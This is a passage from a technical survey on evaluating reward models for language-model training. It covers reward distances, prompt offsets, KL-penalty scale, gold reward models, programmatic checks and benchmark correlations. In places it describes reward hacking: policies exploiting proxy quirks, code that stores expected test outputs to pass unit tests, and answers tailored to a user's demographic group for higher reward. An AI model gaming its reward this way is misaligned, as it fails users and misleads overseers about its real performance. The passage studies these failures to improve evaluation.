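The pooled distance makes the harmless candidate look almost unrelated to the true reward and the reversed candidate, the worst possible one, look excellent. Centring the scores, which means subtracting each prompt's average from that prompt's scores, fixes this. The true reward and the harmless candidate then both become 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, so the distance between them is 0, while the reversed candidate's distance from the true reward is 1.

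The average score subtracted for each prompt should come from responses that make sense for that prompt. EPIC would not centre the scores this way, even if an evaluator treated the whole response as one action, because it uses the same distribution of actions in every state. It would average over responses drawn without regard to the prompt, such as a bread recipe in reply to a tax question. Subtracting that average would still cancel the original offset, but it would add a new one from the reward model's arbitrary scores for irrelevant answers.

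Real reward models have prompt offsets. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and scored the same response under both versions with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone as white or male. This constant difference does not affect group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), because that training algorithm compares responses only within a prompt.

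In the same experiment, responses scored higher under the prompt that the model had written them for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Centring would not remove this bonus, because it depends on the response as well as the prompt. A model can therefore raise its reward during training by tailoring answers to the user's demographic group.

Centring is the right choice for predicting regret but can be wrong for other uses of a reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied the selection of training data, where developers keep the highest-scoring responses from many prompts at once. They used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer data set, each with four responses rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% of responses. With raw scores, the responses selected by six open reward models had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with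 2.83 for a random selection. Centring the scores on separately sampled reference responses lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33.

The offsets evidently carried some information about which prompts had good responses. In a separate training experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the reward model with the best accuracy within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%) selected a set rated 0.118 points lower. An evaluator therefore has to know how the scores will be used before deciding which differences to ignore.

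### The scale of the scores

EPIC and STARC both treat a reward and five times that reward as identical. This is correct for an agent that simply maximises return, but not for one with a KL penalty. For each prompt, the penalised objective can be rewritten as

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

where

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty. It is best because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief: π_ref is the starting belief, and e^(r/β) is the evidence that the reward supplies. Multiplying r by 5 makes the evidence much stronger, exactly as if someone had divided β by 5. A prompt offset, by contrast,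 cancels when Z(x) divides the result.

Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The true rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1.

| Training reward | Chance of better response | True return | KL penalty | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

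The policy trained on the larger reward has a worse penalised return than no training, even though its reward is at distance 0 from the true reward. It is the best of the three policies if only true return counts. An experimenter therefore has to decide, before measuring regret, whether staying close to the reference policy is valuable in itself or only a precaution against errors in the reward.

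The precaution matters when the reward has errors. In the earlier three-outcome example, reducing the penalty weight from 1 to 0.2 raised the chance of choosing the trap from 3% to 73%. Keeping the weight at 1 and multiplying the candidate's scores by 5 would have the same effect. No scale-invariant distance could distinguish the original, fairly safe scores from the dangerous multiplied ones.

In practice, scale may matter less than the formula implies. Developers can choose β separately for each reward model, which compensates for a uniform change of scale. But a single β can't correct a reward model whose scores are stretched on coding prompts and not on others. Some training methods also discard the reward's scale. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) note in *PoEM* that their GRPO and DPO recipes do this, so the trained policies move about equally far from the reference policy whatever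 the reward. Best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, depends only on the order of the scores.

When the penalty does apply as written, the formula above also implies that the penalised regret from training on a candidate is exactly β times the KL divergence of the candidate's best policy from the true reward's best policy. In the two-response example, this regret is 0.28, the difference between 0.62 and 0.34. A distance based on this regret would be unaffected by prompt offsets and would respond correctly to scale, but computing it would still require the true reward.

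### Responses that no sample contains

An evaluator can check every transition in an MDP with 32 states, but only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could give to a prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token responses. Most are gibberish, but allowing only ten sensible tokens at each position still leaves 10¹⁰⁰.

This number alone doesn't show that a reward model is wrong about the responses nobody checked. The random rewards in the STARC experiment had unrelated values for different transitions, whereas a neural network tends to give similar scores to similar texts. Without that tendency, training a reward model on any practical number of comparisons would be hopeless. The danger is that the reward model overrates particular kinds of response that are rare in the sample.

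Suppose the reference policy writes such a response once in a million attempts. A test set of 10,000 responses then has only a 1% chance of containing one. If the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else and β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty writes it 99.8% of the time, because the higher score multiplies its odds by e²⁰, about 485 million.

EPIC's constant K would have to cover the same factor. If the coverage distribution is the reference policy, the penalty keeps the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the sampled ones finite, but the ratio can be as large as e^(range of scores/β). That is better than having no coverage, but a K of several hundred million would make any bound like EPIC's useless in practice.

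*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two sources of this problem. The reward model is trained on one distribution of prompts, with responses from the reference policy. After tuning, the prompts may come from a different distribution, and the responses come from the tuned policy. A reward model can therefore have low error on held-out data but fail on new prompts, new kinds of response, or both. New levels in a procedurally generated game resemble new prompts, while a newly trained policy changes the responses.

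Hamidieh and colleagues' method, PoEM, predicts the policy that training on a new reward would produce, so developers can look for problems without running that training. It combines language models already trained on other rewards, fitting their weights in the combination to a small sample of responses scored by the new reward. Its coverage score measures how well the existing models account for the new reward on held-out samples. Of 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed to recover half of the real training run's gain in reward or to get closer to its policy than the reference model was. Of 27 predictions with low coverage, 15 failed.

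This could let an evaluator preview a policy before a full training run. But Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a new reward may lead a policy to exploit rare responses outside the sample. If so, the prediction could fail despite a high coverage score. They have not tested whether the method predicts such unintended effects.

### No written true reward

The true reward is known in every gridworld and simulator described so far because someone wrote it. People can also write a reward function for some narrow properties of text, such as whether a response has fewer than 200 words, but nobody has written one that computes how helpful or honest a response is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues assume in *Direct Preference Optimization* that an underlying reward generates people's choices, but they note that developers have no access to it.

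Even the assumption that a single true reward exists is doubtful, because people disagree. Suppose 60% of people value response A over response B by 1 point, and 40% value B over A by 3 points. If each person always picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by 0.41. But on average, people value B more than A by 0.6 points.

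An agent that maximises the learned reward picks A. Its regret is 0 if the true reward is defined as the majority's choice, but its normalised regret is 1 if the true reward is defined as the average value. More data would not settle which definition is right, because that depends on how to weigh different people's wishes. The comparisons would look the same if everyone slightly preferred A and chose inconsistently, in which case A would be right by either definition.

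The simulated labeller in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues based its choices on a single known reward and made random mistakes, which enough comparisons would average out. Human errors, however, can be systematic. If most labellers overlook the same false claim, collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident that the response containing it is good.

### Reward distances in recent work

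As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied EPIC or STARC to reward models for text and compared the distances with regret. One reason is probably that the true reward is unavailable. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes distance metrics as particularly suitable when data sets with ground-truth rewards are available.

The closest applications of EPIC still use environments with a known reward. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to vision-language models, which process images and text and can score how well an agent is doing from images. Fine-tuning lowered the distance from the true reward in every environment tested. This shows that EPIC can be computed for a large pretrained model, but the environments have ordinary states and actions, so the problems with text don't arise.

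*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares rewards from several rounds of automated design with a reference reward, in MuJoCo and in MT10, a set of ten robot tasks. A useful distance should have a clearly negative correlation with benchmark score, since a larger distance should go with a lower score. But the rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was +0.08 in MuJoCo and −0.08 in MT10.

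EPIC may not be the only reason the distance had almost no predictive value. The transitions came from a competent policy, and the Mirage example showed how much this kind of coverage can miss. The estimates used only 128 samples for canonicalisation, compared with 32,768 in most of the original experiments. The benchmark score may also measure something other than return under the reference reward, in which case a different reward could score just as well. Still, an evaluator might easily make the same choices.

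Evaluators can also compare text reward models with one another, as Gleave and colleagues suggested for cases without a true reward. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this with a distance based on Kendall's τ, the same kind of rank statistic as in the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It finds that reward models seem to inherit biases from the pretrained models they are built on. Reward models may therefore agree because they share a pretrained model rather than because they are correct.

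### Why small counterexamples still count

These differences make it hard to generalize good results to language models. For example, VAL's advantage over EPIC in random MDPs may depend on the shaping and impossible transitions in those MDPs. It could disappear for a reward model whose scores need only centring.

Negative results carry over to language models more easily than positive ones, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. The three-outcome example with the trap refutes the claim that high held-out accuracy guarantees low regret. The example doesn't depend on a gridworld, since the outcomes could be three responses to a prompt and the agent could be a language model choosing among them. The guarantee would still fail if there were 10⁴⁷⁰ other responses to choose from.

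A counterexample must match the claim it is used against. The proof that EPIC lacks STARC's guarantees relies on rewards for impossible transitions, and text has far more of these than any gridworld. But the example in which shaping on the starting state ruins ERC, the distance based on episode returns, fails if the evaluator centres the returns for each prompt. It therefore refutes only the uncorrected method, and whether the corrected one works remains open.

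A counterexample also doesn't show how often a method fails. The trap shows that 96% accuracy can coincide with the worst possible regret, but not whether this happens to one reward model in ten or one in a million. Estimating the failure rate requires a realistic set of reward models and a way to measure the harm they do.

Small text tasks could fill part of the gap. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and responses five tokens long, each prompt has only 100,000 possible responses. A computer could list them all, calculate the best policy under the KL penalty, and use a written true reward to measure regret exactly for hundreds of learned rewards. Such a task would have the same kind of transitions, prompt offsets and penalty as a real language model, so it would test a reward distance more fairly than a maze does.

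## What language-model studies use in place of a true reward

Studies of full-size language models need a substitute for the true reward, and most use one of three:

- A gold reward model is a reward model that the experimenter treats as the true reward.
- A programmatic check is a program that marks a response right or wrong, for example by comparing it with a reference answer or by running unit tests on code.
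- Downstream scores are the results of the tuned language model on benchmarks, such as sets of maths problems.

Unlike a reward that the experimenter writes, the substitutes used in language-model studies are proxies for something else, such as human judgement or whether code works, and they can measure it incorrectly.

### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the gold-model design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, a gold reward model replaces human labellers. Experimenters use its scores to label the better response in each pair, and train smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimise a policy against a proxy and score the policy's responses with both reward models.

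The proxy's score almost always rises, while the gold score rises at first and then often falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as a measure of overoptimisation, which is how much the policy exploits quirks of the proxy.

Unlike a fixed set of human labels, a gold model can score any response, including ones that only the tuned policy writes. The experimenter still can't calculate full regret, because nobody knows which possible response has the highest gold score. With best-of-n, though, the gold model can score all n samples, so the experimenter can calculate the exact regret within that set. If four samples have gold scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the proxy picks the one that scored 3, the normalised regret is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

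The gold model is a learned reward with its own errors. Experimenters usually make it much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a neural network to capture. But both models may differ from people in the same way. Suppose one unit of padding in a response lowers its value to people by 1, raises the gold score by 1 and raises the proxy score by 2. Training on the proxy then adds padding, which raises both scores but makes the responses worse. An experimenter who saw only the scores would conclude that the proxy was working.

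Results from this design are therefore exact for the gold model but only suggestive of human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends also evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that in reinforcement learning, the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt matters as well as the model's accuracy.

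A short calculation shows why. Take the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β, and let η = 1/β measure how hard the developer optimises it. For a single prompt, the true return changes with η at the rate

Cov(r̂, r) = ρ × σ_cand × σ_true

where r̂ is the candidate's score and r is the true reward. The covariance, the correlation ρ and the two standard deviations all refer to the policy's current responses. Even with ρ = 1, progress is slow if σ_cand is small.

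Suppose an untuned policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, with true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so its true return is 1.5. Of two candidate rewards, one ranks all four responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, while the other swaps the best two but gives the responses clearly different scores.

| Candidate's scores | Pairwise accuracy | True return, β = 1 | True return, β = 0.1 | True return, best-of-16 |
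|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 100% | 1.62 | 2.49 | 2.99 |
| 2, 3, 1, 0 | 83% | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.01 |

At β = 1, training with the less accurate candidate produces the better policy, but with a weaker penalty, the more accurate candidate does. Best-of-16 also gives better results with the more accurate candidate, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Rescaling the scores would fix the first candidate, but not a reward model whose scale differs between prompts. The variance also depends on the policy, and accuracy on a fixed test set can't measure that dependence. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's responses and nearly identical scores to another's.

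### Programmatic checks

Programmatic checks avoid the errors of a learned judge and work well when a task has one right answer in one form, but many tasks do not. When Malik and colleagues built the maths part of their benchmark, long answers and differences in rounding and units caused problems for exact-match checkers. They used a language model to compare the answers instead, but it also made mistakes, so they verified every example by hand. They also left DROP, a standard test, out of their evaluation of tuned models because of problems extracting answers.

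These errors can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose a check accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2". One reward model picks a correct answer to 90% of the problems, and half of those answers are written as fractions. Another picks a correct answer to only 60%, always written as a decimal. The check gives the better reward model a score of 45% and the worse one 60%.

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) relies on a strict check of this kind. It studies tool calls, the instructions a language model uses to run an outside program such as a calculator or a search engine. On most of its tests, a response is correct only if every tool name and argument matches the reference. Its benchmark, FC-RewardBench, contains 1,500 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect call. In 78 of these pairs, the error is a missing optional parameter. Such a call would work if the tool's default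 setting did what the user asked, but an exact match would still reject it.

Bad work can also pass a check. Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that stores the expected outputs can pass. An untuned model might rarely write such a program, but reinforcement learning on the test results would reward the model every time it did.

Even a perfect check may cover only part of the goal. Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed instructions such as answering without the letter "u". They point out that it isn't clear whether a poor answer that follows the instruction is better than a good one that breaks it. To limit this problem, they took all the responses to a prompt from the same language model and dropped the instructions that lowered response quality the most.

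### Downstream scores after tuning

Developers ultimately want a better language model, so many studies use each reward model to select responses or train a policy, then test the results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), an early study of this kind, found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies.

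Malik et al. and Agarwal et al. have since repeated the comparison on a larger scale. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies reward models that explain their verdicts, and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) studies preferences that differ between users.

| Study | Reward models | Starting policies | Optimisation | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | 1 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
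| Agarwal and colleagues | 11 | 6 | Best-of-32 | 0.84 (mean) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 1 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (ranks) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 1 | PPO | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | 1 | PPO | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 1 | PPO, no KL penalty | 0.37 (ranks) |

The 0.72 is a calculation from the published scores, as is the count of seven reward models for R-Align.

Best-of-n optimizes much less strongly than reinforcement learning. It can return a response only if that response is among the n samples, so it raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most n. A response that the original policy writes once in a million attempts appears at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16, however high its score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the earlier example, the best policy under the KL penalty wrote a response that was originally this rare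 99.8% of the time. A high correlation under best-of-n is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n results

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues then had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has had no preference training. They averaged the results over seven standard tests.

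They chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response mattered less, and results on the different tests stopped correlating with one another. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that a reward model can improve substantially. Accuracy may be less informative for developers working with stronger models.

Agarwal and colleagues did vary the policy, using six language models, and the average correlation per model ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. But three of the eleven reward models were their own, trained specifically on tool calls, and the other eight were general-purpose models that mostly did worse on the benchmark. The gap between these two groups could account for much of the correlation, as the gap between good and bad rewards did in PointMaze.

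Their more detailed results also show that best-of-32 doesn't always help. On tasks with several turns of conversation, selection by their largest reward model lowered the accuracy of all four xLAM-2 language models, with the biggest drop from 67% to 61.6%. The random sampling that best-of-32 needs may explain some of the decline, because the comparison was with each model's single most predictable response.

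### RewardBench 2 after reinforcement learning

For the PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and tested the resulting models on nine tasks. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05. The untuned model scored 54.1 on average, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

They call a reward model on-policy if it comes from the same model family as the policy and they trained it on similar prompts. (In reinforcement learning, the term usually describes data that the current policy generates.) Three of the five off-policy reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu but different fine-tuning. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO training.

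| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| On-policy, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Off-policy | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark is not useful for choosing among the nine strong on-policy models. Their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies trained on them differ by only 1.2, and the correlation is slightly negative (−0.26). The off-policy results are more worrying because the five models rank in exactly the opposite order on RewardBench 2 and after PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score also did best of all 17 models in best-of-16, yet the policy trained on it scored 54.5, hardly better than no training.

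The overall correlation of 0.72 depends heavily on one weak model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below chance. It was one of the bad reward models, trained on reversed preferences, that Malik and colleagues deliberately included. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.21. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but evaluators rarely have to choose between a terrible model and a good one.

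It isn't clear why off-policy reward models fail. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, but this doesn't explain why the Llama-based ones did so well in best-of-16, where the responses came from the same untuned Tulu model. The problem must therefore come from something that training adds. During training, the responses change as the policy learns, and the size of the score differences begins to matter. The experiment can't separate these two causes. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the KL weight to 0.0325, so it isn't explained by one specific KL setting.

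The narrow range of scores among the strong models also calls for some caution. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across several training settings, so a policy that reached 60 and then collapsed would still count as 60. These scores can therefore hide overoptimisation. The nine tasks may also fail to measure improvements beyond a certain point, which would make better reward models look the same as adequate ones.

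### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes a rationale before it decides which response is better. Lai and colleagues compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on downstream tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

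The rationales were very different. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a rationale that missed the real reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might correctly choose a sympathetic reply to an upset user but justify the choice by its bullet points. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if the rationale is right too:

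fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious share)

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6%.

The published correlations with downstream performance strongly favour the fidelity score. But they appear to cover only seven reward models. Six have published policy scores, and a score of about 54.8 for RRM-32B's policy reproduces the published correlations on HelpSteer3. Removing RRM-32B gives a different picture:

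| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on all three benchmarks, but much of its advantage comes from detecting one bad reward model that accuracy missed completely. That is valuable, but it is only one case. Two of the remaining six models came from Lai and colleagues' own method, which trains a reward model to give the right rationale, and each led to the best policy for its size. The correlation therefore partly reflects the success of that method.

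The fidelity score also relies on a stand-in for the truth, because another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference rationales and judged whether the others matched them. For two of the benchmarks, it wrote them after seeing the correct verdict, so they are plausible reasons but not necessarily the human labellers' own. Lai and colleagues compared its judgements with human ones in 53 cases and found close agreement, but all 53 involved rationales from a single reward model.

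The downstream average also reflects a choice about how much weight to give each test. Across all eight tests, each of the six policies with published scores beat the untuned model's average of 53.9. On the four maths, science and coding tests alone, all six scored below the untuned model's 64.2. The gains came mainly from tests of general conversation. Whether these reward models improved the policy at all therefore depends on the weights, and nothing in the experiment determines which weights are right.

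### Training without a penalty

Ma and colleagues tested a harder kind of preference, where both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's needs. They used each of six reward models to select among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and then to train that model with PPO, without a KL penalty.

A larger language model served as the gold reward model. It judged the results using a list of each user's requirements, which the reward models didn't see. Its judgements matched human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but Ma and colleagues had built those pairs to differ sharply on these requirements, so agreement could be lower on responses from a tuned policy.

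| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The untuned policy scored 0.136. The policy trained with the least accurate reward model, which was only slightly better than guessing, ranked second. Best-of-16 improved on the untuned policy with every reward model, whereas PPO made it worse with two of them. This fits the idea that strong optimisation exposes reward-model errors that mild optimisation does not.

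Ma and colleagues' evidence is too weak to show that accuracy on their benchmark is, as they describe it, a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. The PPO rank correlation was 0.37 across six models, and a random ranking would match or exceed that about a quarter of the time. Their benchmark did better than two older ones, but those had correlations close to zero.

Best-of-16 predicted the ranking after PPO much better here. Its own ranking of the reward models had a correlation of 0.94 with the PPO ranking, and only two neighbouring models changed places. But in RewardBench 2, the ranking among the off-policy models reversed. A best-of-n test takes little compute, so it may be worth running first, but it can't replace full training.

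Some of the PPO results may reflect failed training instead of bad rewards. With Skywork V2 8B as the reward model, the tuned policy scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. The paper's confidence intervals cover the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark, not the variation between training runs, so it's impossible to tell how much of this difference would recur if the training were repeated.

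### Comparison with the simple testbeds

The rise and fall of gold scores matches what Karwowski and colleagues saw in about a fifth of their small decision problems. The collapse with RRM-32B resembles the trap example, where high accuracy coincided with the worst possible regret. Spurious correctness is similar to the shortcut that Michaud and colleagues found in their gridworld reward network. In both studies, examining how the reward model reached its output revealed a problem that its accuracy did not show.

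Training on an accurate reward also worked poorly in Bouncing Balls, where the true reward gave the worst results. Tabular experiments can't show this effect if they use value iteration, which finds an optimal policy whether the values of two actions differ by 1 or by 0.001.

The off-policy failures partly resemble the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues found. But their agents had no pretraining, so their gridworld experiments could not have shown that a reward model and a policy may need to come from the same model family. The experiments also could not have shown anything about rationales, because the reward functions output only numbers.

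The simple testbeds also have no errors in the reward treated as true, but an experimenter could add them. One reward would serve as the real goal, and a slightly wrong copy would stand in for the gold model or programmatic check. Scoring the same evaluation methods against both would show how large the copy's error must be to change which method looks best.
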